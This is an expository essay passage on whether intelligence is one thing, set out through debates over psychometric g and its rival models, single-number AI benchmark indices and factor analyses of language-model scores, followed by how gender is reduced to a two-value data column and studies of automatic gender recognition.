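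Carroll also thought that Gould had misunderstood rotation. Thurstone's axes don't have to be at right angles, and Thurstone himself came to accept that his primary abilities were often correlated, with a general factor behind them. In the four-test example above, if vocabulary and reading correlate at 0.6 because both load on a verbal factor, each has a loading of about 0.77 (0.77 × 0.77 ≈ 0.6), and the same is true of the number tests. A verbal test and a number test can then correlate at 0.3 only if the two factors correlate at 0.5. A "second-order" g is one possible explanation for that correlation, so rotating the axes moved g up a level but didn't get rid of it.

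Gould knew about second-order g but said that it rarely accounted for more than a small percentage of the information in a set of tests. Carroll called this an egregious error and estimated that g typically makes up about half of the variance that a test shares with others. Gould was counting all the information and Carroll only the shared part, but this difference doesn't justify Gould's claim. In the four-test example, second-order g accounts for half of the shared variance and 30% of the total, and neither is a small percentage.

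The educational psychologist Arthur Jensen, one of Gould's main targets, complained in a 1982 review that Gould was attacking straw men and long-abandoned views. In *The g Factor* (1998), he described g as a source of differences between people, not a mental process. He argued that it must have some biological basis because the tests that load most heavily on g also tend to correlate most with measures such as brain size and reaction speed. This is a better kind of argument than pointing to the first component because it uses evidence from outside the tests.

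I think each side's most quotable claim is its weakest. Gould was wrong that rotation makes g vanish, unless "vanish" only means that one can avoid drawing an axis through it. The positive correlations remain after rotation, and any adequate description of the scores has to account for them. Carroll was mostly describing how factor analysts *ought* to think. According to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, g is still most commonly interpreted as a general mechanism that causes the scores to correlate. If so, Gould was right that many people infer a cause from a factor, and that factor analysis alone doesn't justify the inference.

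Carroll cautioned that a g calculated from mostly verbal tests is weighted towards verbal ability, so a good measure needs a varied set of tests. He also noted that psychologists still disagreed about whether g is one trait or a composite of several.

### Thermometer or price index

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) explains a distinction that makes the disagreement easier to follow, between *reflective* and *formative* variables. If several mediocre thermometers are carried through a series of rooms, their readings will correlate, and a factor analysis will find one strong factor, which is temperature. Temperature is a reflective latent variable because it causes the readings. An economic index is formative because it summarises the state of many companies but doesn't cause any of them to do well.

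The two interpretations differ on what happens when someone intervenes. Heating a room raises the reading on every thermometer in it, but holding a match under one thermometer raises only that thermometer's reading and doesn't warm the room. An index, by contrast, rises slightly when one company succeeds, and the only way to raise it is to change something that goes into it.

If g is like temperature, researchers should be able to say what it is. They have proposed mental energy, processing speed, working memory, control of attention and even the functioning of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. None of these explanations is generally accepted. Van der Maas and colleagues complain that even Jensen's book doesn't really explain what g is beyond calling it a biologically based variable.

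The formative reading has its own problem, because an index of test scores can't explain why the scores correlate. Anyone who rejects g as a cause therefore needs another explanation for the positive manifold, and there are two main ones.

### Tests that share ingredients

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson saw as early as 1914 that Spearman's data didn't require a general factor, as Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) recount in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. He supposed that every test draws on a sample of the mind's many small, independent elements, which he called bonds, and that two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

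Suppose there are N elements, each with a variance of 1, and a person's score on a test is the sum of the elements that it uses. One test uses a random share p of them and another uses a random share q. The variances of the scores are then pN and qN. On average the tests have pqN elements in common, so this is their covariance, the amount by which they vary together. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

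r = pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq)

If ten tests each use half of the elements, every pair correlates at √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. When all the correlations are equal, the first component's share of the variance is 1 plus the sum of one test's correlations with the others, all divided by the number of tests, which here is (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55%. Conway and colleagues say g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in real intelligence tests.

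Nobody in this example has a general ability. The elements are independent, so a person who is strong in one is no more likely than anyone else to be strong in another. A psychologist who analysed the ten scores would still find a large g. (Nothing in the calculation depends on the test-takers being human, so it also applies to the general factors that researchers find in AI systems' benchmark scores.)

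Thomson's model also reproduces the pattern in Spearman's table. Since √(pq) equals √p × √q, the correlation is again a product of two loadings, and a test's loading is the square root of the share of elements it uses. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) concludes that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, although they give radically different pictures of how the brain works. Jensen's biological evidence also fits Thomson's model, because anything that correlates slightly with every element will correlate most with the tests that use the most elements, which have the highest loadings.

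Tredoux (2025) replies in *A Gaggle of g's* that Thomson's model is Spearman's reached from a different starting point, and that Thomson himself disavowed it as a literal description of the mind. This is partly right, because each test correlates with the total of a person's elements at √p, which is exactly its loading on g. In the example, the average of the ten tests correlates with that total at 0.95. So g does measure something here, much as net worth measures something about a household, but net worth doesn't cause the savings, property and debts that make it up. Tredoux shows that Thomson and Spearman agree about the numbers, but not that they agree about the cause.

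In his notebook *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, Cosma Shalizi tentatively suggests a way to tell Spearman's model from Thomson's. If a few factors produce many scores, then apart from noise the scores can only vary in a few directions. Thomson's many elements impose no such limit. But Spearman's model also has a specific factor for each test, and these let the scores vary in every direction too.

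Thomson's model also faces empirical objections. Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck pointed out that some very narrow tests have high g loadings, though they should use few elements. Forward and backward digit span are similar but often correlate only modestly, while some tests that seem unrelated correlate strongly. Brain damage can destroy one specific ability, although a model of widely shared elements would suggest general impairment. Van der Maas and colleagues aren't sure that the findings behind these objections are robust. Conway and colleagues' more basic complaint is that Thomson never said what the elements were. His model also doesn't explain why tests form clusters, such as verbal and spatial ones, under g.

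### Attention as a bottleneck

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed *process overlap theory* to fix these two problems. It keeps the idea of overlap but specifies the mental processes involved. Some processes belong to one domain, such as verbal or spatial reasoning, and these produce the clusters. Others control attention, for example by keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions, and tests in every domain use some of them. No single process is necessary for every test, so there is still no general ability.

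The theory also changes how the processes combine. To answer a question correctly, a person has to succeed in every domain that it involves, so the probabilities multiply:

P(correct) = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_D, where each P = eᵏ/(1 + eᵏ) and k = Σ a(Θ − b)

Θ is the person's ability on one process, b is how difficult the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker people. The formula sums over the processes within a domain, so strength in one process can make up for weakness in another. This doesn't work across domains, because the chances of handling each domain's part of the question are multiplied. Someone with a 50% chance of handling the attention part of a puzzle and a 90% chance of handling the spatial part has a 45% chance of solving it. Perfect spatial ability would only raise this to 50%. Weak attention therefore holds people back on many kinds of test.

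Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues (2021) tested the theory in *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*, using data from 228 adults who had taken 18 short intelligence tests and three reaction-time tasks. One task required selective attention (responding to an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it), another required sustained attention (waiting for an italic X in a long stream of letters), and the third measured how fast people made simple choices. All three tasks explained the same part of the positive manifold, which is roughly what one would expect if g were a single thing. If different attention processes lie behind different correlations, each task should have explained a part that the others didn't.

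This is weak evidence against process overlap theory. The test covered only two kinds of attention, and Troche and colleagues say that other processes might behave as predicted. But Conway and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't yet specify which attention processes matter or how they're related. Until it does, anyone can explain away a failed test by saying it used the wrong processes.

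### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues favour an explanation based on development. A child with a larger vocabulary finds it easier to learn to reason, and a child who reasons well picks up new words faster. In their *mutualism* model, abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each one helps the others grow. They borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from each other's presence:

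dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ (summing over every other ability j)

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, and the left-hand side is how fast it is growing. The first term is the growth the ability would have by itself, which starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off as the ability approaches a limit, Kᵢ. The second term is the boost from other abilities, where Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. The limit is a mixture of genetic and environmental influences, Kᵢ = cᵢGᵢ + (1 − cᵢ)Eᵢ, and a person's limits for different abilities are unrelated to one another.

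Growth stops when the right-hand side reaches zero. Rearranging gives

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others. A person with a high limit for vocabulary will finish slightly higher on everything else as well, and this makes the final scores correlate.

If every interaction has the same strength, the model implies exactly the same covariances between tests as a one-factor model with equal loadings. Even weak interactions can produce substantial correlations. With ten abilities whose limits vary equally, a strength of 0.075 makes all the final scores correlate at about 0.5, and the first component then accounts for 55% of the variance. A general ability with a loading of 0.71 on each test produces the same correlations, as does Thomson's model when each test uses half of the elements.

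The mutualism model also accounts for some facts about development, such as how poorly early childhood tests predict later intelligence and how g's heritability rises with age. The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that g seems to be stable from about age three, whereas mutualism implies that the correlations should build up over childhood. He also thought it unlikely that a network of interactions would happen to produce a pattern that one factor can describe. Van der Maas and Kan, who both advocate the model, replied that his main premise was wrong. Richard Nisbett and colleagues criticized the model for not separating genetic from environmental effects. The equation for Kᵢ includes both, but van der Maas and colleagues concede that it leaves out the outside environment, which changes as a child grows. They also call the model too simple because it assumes that abilities help each other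 equally in everyone.

Some researchers have tried to settle the matter by comparing statistical fit. Kan and colleagues found that networks, in which subtests are linked directly to each other, fit intelligence data better than models with g at the top. But Schmank and colleagues think such networks suit process overlap theory as well as mutualism, so a good fit wouldn't show which theory was right. Van der Maas and colleagues think that a general cause, overlap and mutual help might all contribute.

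### What g predicts

Defenders of g often say that none of this matters much, because g predicts things people care about. Conway and colleagues, who don't believe in a general ability, agree that g predicts school achievement, job performance, income, health and how long people live. This is good evidence against the idea that IQ tests measure only the ability to take IQ tests. A dataset builder who wants to predict exam results has a good reason to include an IQ column.

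The predictive success of g isn't evidence that g is a single cause. Suppose that performance in some job depends only on a random quarter of Thomson's elements. It will correlate with each of the ten tests at √(0.5 × 0.25), or about 0.35, and with their average at about 0.48. Employers could usefully choose staff by the average, even though no general ability exists in the example. An index can predict things because it combines many separate influences into one number, which is also why it is useful as a summary. Some of g's predictive success may also come from how tests are used, when schools give more to the children who score well.

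Interventions are more informative, because the models predict different results. If g is a single cause, practising one kind of puzzle should improve only that score, while anything that raises g should improve them all. In Thomson's model, strengthening some of the elements improves scores on the tests that use them. In the mutualism example with ten abilities, raising a child's limit for one ability eventually raises each of the others by about a fifth as much. Van der Maas and colleagues note that training in one skill often has only weak effects, limited to related skills, and that their model still produces a positive manifold when most of its interactions are absent. Correlations from a single round of testing can't show which of these accounts is right, even with a million people in the dataset.

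## The same compression in scores for AI systems

AI companies and independent testers also reduce a language model's scores on many tests, called benchmarks, to one number, which they often call intelligence. Language models are the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Two current indices calculate that number in quite different ways.

### An average and a fitted scale

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 as a weighted average of nine benchmarks in four categories, each worth a quarter of the total:

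| Category | Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Simulated office projects lasting several weeks | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across several business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench | Tasks at a computer's command line | 10% |
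| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific tasks at the command line | 15% |
| | CritPt | Research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with credit for not making answers up | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Hard questions of reasoning and knowledge | 10% |

Most of these results are already percentages. AA-Briefcase relies partly on judges who compare two models' work and pick the better one, so the company turns the results into an Elo rating, the kind that ranks chess players. It then converts the rating into a number between 0 and 1:

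contribution = (Elo − 500) / 2000

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its medium setting, has a rating of 1,000 by definition, so it contributes 0.25. The company chose the 500 and the 2,000, and other choices would change the models' totals. (The judges are language models too, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.)

The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives an example of the averaging. Mistral Large 4 has an overall score of 26.0, the average of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. An office that cared only about knowledge work and general questions would give the same model 36, while a laboratory that cared only about coding and science would give it 16.

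Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, gave Anthropic's newest model 65 on its index, putting it first, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Such scores can only be compared within one version of the index. Version 4.0 dropped tests that the best models had mastered, and VentureBeat reported that top models scored 50 or below on the new scale. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a long task using tools. In August it upgraded the models that grade the answers, which raised scores slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

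The research organisation Epoch AI doesn't set weights by hand. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It assumes that each model has a single capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them like this:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Epoch AI counts models as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks as more difficult if capable models do badly on them. This is no more circular than solving simultaneous equations. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The approach comes from educational testing, where pupils may sit different exams, and it lets Epoch compare models that have no benchmarks in common.

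The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two values determine the scale for all other scores. In *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra. A few days later, Epoch AI reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

Under the formula, the effect of a five-point gain depends on the benchmark. Epoch gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model that moves from 169 to 174 should improve from about 87% to 91% on WeirdML, but only from 99.3% to 99.8% on ARC-AGI, which is too small a difference to notice.

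Like the price index in the last section, Artificial Analysis's total summarises the scores without explaining them. Epoch AI treats C more like a temperature that produces the scores, and compares the ECI to an IQ test that captures "a broad, underlying capability". But each model has only one C because Epoch wrote the formula that way, and the formula would still produce a number for models with very uneven abilities. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field, and it publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

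### Do the scores behave like one ability?

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in models' scores. They began with 3,862 models listed on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. They cut the list to 591 by removing near-copies, which they identified from similarities in scores, names and sizes. They then compared the remaining models on 12 tests.

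AI systems' scores on all the tests were positively correlated. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 when people take mental tests. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in the AI systems' scores.

The choice of tests probably explains part of this. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a single battery of multiple-choice exam questions, and none tested spatial ability. Many were also very long, which reduces random error and so raises correlations. Among the six shortest tests the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than in people.

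Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general ability" because they weren't sure it was intelligence. A model might score well because its training covered similar material (achievement), rather than because it can solve problems that are new to it. Gignac had argued elsewhere that there was more evidence for achievement. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that Ilić and Gignac settled on achievement for this factor too, but they left the question open.

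In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in Artificial Analysis's data for 156 models on ten benchmarks. They saw this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. They also gave ten models a picture puzzle in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. Psychologists think highly of such puzzles as tests of reasoning in people, but the models' scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on standard benchmarks. Ten models is a very small sample, but the result is a reason to doubt that the benchmarks' general factor is the same as human g.

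Krakauer's study adds time. He collected scores for 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, although more than half of the possible scores were missing. Nineteen models had results on all five of his core benchmarks, and the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance among them. He then split the models by release date and used four benchmarks:

| Release period | Models | First component's share |
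|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 – 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the general factor weakened as companies began to specialise, for example by building models that reason at length before answering. The 64% is very poor evidence for this. When he shuffled the scores of seven models to remove any real relationship between the tests, the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty. With four models, that would happen more often. He acknowledges that he can't confirm a second factor in this group. The five core benchmarks provide better evidence, since the first component's share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, but each of those groups has only seven models.

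### Why a general factor might appear

Newer models are better at almost everything, and this is enough to make scores correlate. Krakauer found that release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance on each core benchmark. If it explained 60% on all five and the scores had nothing else in common, every pair of benchmarks would correlate at 0.6, and the first component would account for (1 + 4 × 0.6)/5, or 68%, of the variance. A large general factor would appear even if scores on different benchmarks were uncorrelated among models released on the same day.

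After Krakauer removed the linear time trend, the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance, so release date isn't the whole explanation. Models released at the same time also differ in size, and Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

Shared training data could have a similar effect. Developers train models on overlapping collections of internet text, and a model that absorbs more of it will tend to learn more law, medicine and history at once. This is close to Thomson's account of human intelligence, in which tests correlate because they draw on some of the same small elements.

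Developers also know which benchmarks people will look at. A company that prepares its model for one popular test will probably prepare it for the others, which raises all of the model's scores together. Preparing for only one test would weaken the correlations. Scores reported under one name may also come from different models, in which case their average doesn't describe any single model. *The Benchmark Trap* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks.

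These explanations undermine only the inference from a general factor to a single mechanism inside the models, the same inference that Gould objected to in people. They don't imply that the models are weak, since a model that is better at everything because it's newer, larger and trained on more text is still better at everything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped to solve mathematical problems that had long been open, and it did so whatever one calls the ability involved.

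### A description that is also praise

OpenAI's announcement also called GPT-6 Astra the most intelligent model in the world. This is both a claim about what the model can do and a compliment. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) calls intelligence a *thick concept*, one that describes and evaluates at the same time. Another is "open-minded", which describes how someone responds to new evidence and praises them for it.

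They argue that IQ tests and AI benchmarks are built in the same way. Someone selects standard tasks, scores performance on them, and often weights the results to produce a ranking. Because "intelligence" is partly a term of praise, research alone cannot determine which tasks belong, and designers also have to decide which abilities are worth having. The language benchmark SuperGLUE averaged eight tasks into a single score for general language understanding. The designers of a later benchmark, HELM, reported several measures instead and included the detection of toxic language. They said openly that these choices reflected social priorities.

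Psychologists defend the validity of IQ by showing that it predicts outcomes in education, work and health, which they pick because people care about them. Benchmark designers also have to decide what a good score should predict, since no test predicts everything.

One way to avoid these choices would be to define the concept statistically. For human intelligence, the psychologists Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham suggested that researchers study g and not try to settle what the word "intelligence" covers. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that g covers only the most general level of ability and doesn't determine which narrower abilities matter. Epoch's index has a similar limitation, because a statistical model infers how difficult each benchmark is, but people choose the benchmarks. Epoch says it looks for ones that are "economically valuable", among other things.

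The Artificial Analysis index also supports their argument. Nothing about language models makes science worth exactly 25% of the index. In AutomationBench-AA, a model that completes every objective but violates one guardrail (a condition it mustn't break) scores zero on that task, so someone decided that the violation outweighs the work. When version 4.0 came out, the researcher Aravind Sundar wrote on X that "intelligence is being measured less by recall and more by economically useful action", in a post that VentureBeat quoted. That is a change in what the testers value, not necessarily in the models.

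However, the argument proves less than it might seem to. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li define ethical values broadly enough to include any view about what is worth pursuing, so by their definition, deciding what to put on a map also involves ethics. Once designers have chosen the tasks, whether a model's code passes the tests is a question of fact.

How much the choice of tasks matters is also an empirical question. Suppose two designers with different values each build an index from six tests, with none in common, and all the tests correlate at the 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found. The two indices will correlate at

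(6 × 0.73) / (1 + 5 × 0.73) = 0.94

The designers would nearly always agree about two models that were far apart, and would disagree mostly about close competitors. Those are the comparisons that get attention, especially now that the gap between top models is shrinking, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on one index and roughly level with it on the other.

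### Borrowing a list of abilities from psychology

Another way to choose the tasks is to use an existing list, as *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) does. As Krakauer summarises it, the paper defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It bases the measurement on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a taxonomy that psychologists developed from decades of factor analysis. The taxonomy has g at the top, about 16 broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and short-term memory below that, and narrower skills at the bottom.

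This approach uses a list that psychologists drew up for people, so no AI company could have chosen it to suit its own model. It also encourages testers to look at abilities that popular benchmarks leave out. Ilić and Gignac found no tests of short-term memory or processing speed in their database.

Some critics object to treating general intelligence as a level a system reaches. Gignac and Eva Szodorai argued in 2024 that psychologists use the term for the positive correlations between abilities, which appear in people at every level of ability. Krakauer makes the same point. On this view, a group of poor models could show general intelligence if those that did better on one test also did better on the others. This is mostly a disagreement about a word, and Hendrycks and colleagues can use it for a level. But if they do, evidence for g in people doesn't show that their definition picks out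 a single thing in machines.

A more serious worry is that the taxonomy, which describes how abilities vary among people, may not fit machines, whose abilities needn't group in the same way. When Ilić and Gignac tried to sort their 12 tests into four of its broad abilities, the statistical model gave impossible results, including negative variances. The data supported only a general factor and one combined factor for knowledge and reading. This wasn't a very good test of the taxonomy, because the benchmarks were makeshift. For example, one test counted as fluid reasoning asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Still, anyone who applies the taxonomy to machines needs evidence that its categories hold for them.

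Krakauer also objects to testing models without tools, which he compares to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. He argues that the ability belongs to the person or model together with the tools. If he's right, a score always depends partly on which tools the tester allows.

### One model, several scores

Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how large this effect can be. In this benchmark, the player must explore unfamiliar environments and work out how to solve them. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. Quoting only Astra's best result therefore makes it appear to lead, but Fable leads when both models use the standard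 setup.

GPT-6 Astra had already scored 99.9% in September, also with an adapted setup. MindStudio, a software company, argues that this needn't be unfair. The adapter preserves the model's reasoning between steps, and if OpenAI's products normally do the same, the result may be closer to what customers get. The problem was that OpenAI's chart compared it with results for older models tested under less favourable conditions. Neither 100% nor 70.3% is the "real" score, and both are far above the scores of leading models when ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, which were all below 1%.

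Test conditions affect people's scores too. In one of Haznitrama and colleagues' tasks, people searched for tokens hidden in boxes. They scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, as the models always could.

Even the format of the answers can change a ranking. Haznitrama and colleagues gave several models from 2025 the same written pattern puzzles twice, first with eight options and then with a blank space:

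| Model | Multiple choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |

GPT-5 came last of the three in one format and first in the other.

A model's score also depends on the rule for counting successes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average was 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Some fall is inevitable under the stricter rule, because a model with an independent 97% chance of being right each time will be right five times in a row only 86% of the time.

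The single-try figure may be the relevant one for someone who checks every answer, since they can tolerate occasional mistakes. The consistent figure matters more for a system that runs unattended. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

### Predicting real work

The best defence of a single index is that it helps people choosing among dozens of models predict how well each will do on work they care about. As with g, this defence doesn't require intelligence to be one thing, or even the index to measure what it is named for.

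There is some evidence for this. When Epoch launched the ECI, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind the index, uses the scale to forecast capabilities and look for sudden accelerations in progress. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper, and some of its researchers helped write it. Artificial Analysis says it is confident that its own index is the most useful comparison available. Evidence that the index predicts results on jobs outside its nine benchmarks would be more convincing.

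In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) doubt that intelligence tests for AI predict much of practical value. They found that models with higher scores on earlier versions of ARC-AGI weren't necessarily preferred in LMArena, where users vote between two answers, and weren't reliably better at practical tasks. But this evidence concerns one style of puzzle, and an index that already includes office work and coding could predict practical performance much better.

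They propose measuring *generality*, a model's average performance over the tasks in some environment:

generality of M = average of f_M(t), for tasks t drawn from Q

Here f_M(t) is model M's score on task t, and Q gives the frequency of each kind of task. The aim is to avoid relying on either a hidden quantity called intelligence or a permanent list of important tasks.

The Artificial Analysis index almost has this form, with its weights as a rough version of Q. The company could keep the same arithmetic and stop calling the result intelligence. A law firm could replace the weights with the mix of tasks its own staff do, which would give it a better guide to which model to buy. Someone would still have to choose Q, so Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li's point about values applies here too.

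Epoch's C can fairly compare a model that took only easy tests with one that took only hard ones, provided that other models link the two sets of tests. A plain average can't do this, so Dhar and colleagues go too far when they say that a hidden quantity adds nothing. C is useful for comparing models even if nothing inside them corresponds to it, and one can check how useful by measuring how well it predicts a model's scores on tests the model hasn't yet taken.

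## How gender becomes a column with two values

Information about gender is usually lost before anything is recorded, because the form has two boxes and each person ticks one. Averaging test scores, by contrast, discards information after the test. Readers can also rarely tell from the heading "gender" what the tick refers to.

Andrea is an invented person who grew up in England and now works as a tour guide in Rome. Andrea has a beard, usually wears a suit, and identifies as neither a man nor a woman.

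| What "gender" might record | Where the value comes from | Andrea's value |
|---|---|---|
| Sex assigned at birth | A midwife looked at the newborn | Female |
| Legal sex | Andrea's current passport | Male |
| Gender identity | Andrea's own answer | Non-binary |
| Gender expression | Andrea's clothes, hair and manner | Masculine |
| A guess from a face | Software that analyses photographs | Male |
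| A guess from a name | Software with a list of English names | Female |
| Grammatical gender | The Italian word for a guide, *la guida* | Feminine |

(With a list of Italian names the software would have guessed "male", since Andrea is a man's name in Italy. *La guida* is feminine for every guide, bearded or not.)

In *Fairness Through Feedback*, Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025) distinguish sex, gender and gender expression. Sex concerns bodily features such as chromosomes, hormones and reproductive organs. Gender, as they use the word, is a person's own sense of who they are, and gender expression is how the person looks and behaves to others. Gender matches the sex on the birth record in the way society expects for *cisgender* people, but not for *transgender* people.

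One column seems enough because most people would get the same answer in nearly every row. But Andrea's answer is F in three rows and M in three others, so either letter could accurately record some of them.

If a clinic copies M from the passport, it may never invite Andrea for cervical screening. The birth record is also only a stand-in, because the clinic needs to know whether Andrea has a cervix, and a surgeon may have removed it. A researcher who studies how strangers treat people needs to know what strangers see, which neither document shows. An analyst who merges the clinic's records with the passport office's may find an F next to an M and change one of them, mistaking it for a typing error.

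### What the builders of gender recognition assumed

Automatic gender recognition is software that labels people male or female, usually from photographs or video. Researchers have proposed using it to count the women who walk into a shop, to show car adverts to men and dress adverts to women, and to alert staff when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a bathroom. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) investigated how the people building this software understood gender.

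Keyes went through the archives of seven leading journals and conferences in pattern recognition and found 58 relevant papers, published between 1995 and 2017. Keyes read each one for three assumptions, stated or implied: that gender has exactly two categories (binary), that a person's gender can't change (immutable), and that it consists in visible features of the body (physiological).

| | Binary | Immutable | Physiological |
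|---|---|---|---|
| Papers mainly about gender recognition | 92.9% | 71.4% | 82.1% |
| Papers that used it only to test a general method | 96.7% | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| All 58 papers | 94.8% | 72.4% | 60.3% |

The bottom row corresponds to 55, 42 and 35 papers. Most of the remaining papers either didn't discuss the matter or relied on other aspects of appearance, such as lipstick, so they didn't offer a different view of gender.

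The first column is the most reliable, because anyone can check whether a dataset has labels other than male and female. It doesn't show what the researchers believed, though, since they may have used two labels because the dataset came with two. The figures for immutability depend more on interpretation. In one of Keyes's examples, researchers suspected that a photograph labelled "female" showed "a man in a wig". In another, a team listed gender with age and race as "biological traits", and Keyes infers that the team thought people couldn't change their gender. This is weak evidence, since people can call a trait biological without thinking it's permanent.

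Keyes coded the papers alone, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed. They also chose the venues by how often researchers cite them, and acknowledge that this may have missed important papers in more specialised journals. They doubt those papers would have changed the findings, because the ones they found were so consistent.

Keyes then looked at 12 papers that used such software, mostly to study people on social media. None mentioned any limit in how the software represents gender. One team compared the software's output with what Twitter users wrote about themselves. The software labelled 82% of the 2,433 users with words like "wife" or "mom" in their profiles as female, and 86% of the 2,033 users with words like "husband" or "dad" as male.

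### Interviews and a test

In the same year, Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, in *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*, asked 13 transgender and gender-nonconforming people what they thought of the technology. The researchers recruited participants through Facebook groups, personal contacts and flyers in community centres. Three of the participants worked in technology. In interviews that usually lasted over an hour, participants discussed their own experiences and imagined encounters with the software in shops, security systems and robots.

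All 13 had serious concerns, and none could think of a way the software would benefit the people it was used on. Seven said that being misgendered by a machine would be worse than by a person, some because people think of computers as objective. Three thought it would be less bad, including one who would just conclude that the machine was stupid, and three expected it to feel the same.

Interviews with thirteen volunteers can't show how common these opinions are among transgender people, and most of the volunteers were reacting to products they hadn't encountered. The interviews are better evidence of why the participants held these opinions. Several rejected the idea that a face reveals gender at all, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't have satisfied them.

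Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, first examined ten commercial services that analyse images. Eight classified gender, all with two values. Seven of these used "male" and "female" or their initials, while Clarifai called its field "gender appearance" and used "masculine" and "feminine".

They then collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags people had used to describe their own gender, and ran them through five of the services. Google's doesn't classify gender, so the accuracy figures cover only the other four. The team counted "female" as correct for #woman and #transwoman, and "male" as correct for #man and #transman.

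| Hashtag | Average correct | Lowest and highest service |
|---|---|---|
| #woman | 98.3% | 95.1% – 100% |
| #man | 97.6% | 95.4% – 99.4% |
| #transwoman | 87.3% | 77.4% – 94.3% |
| #transman | 70.5% | 61.7% – 76.0% |
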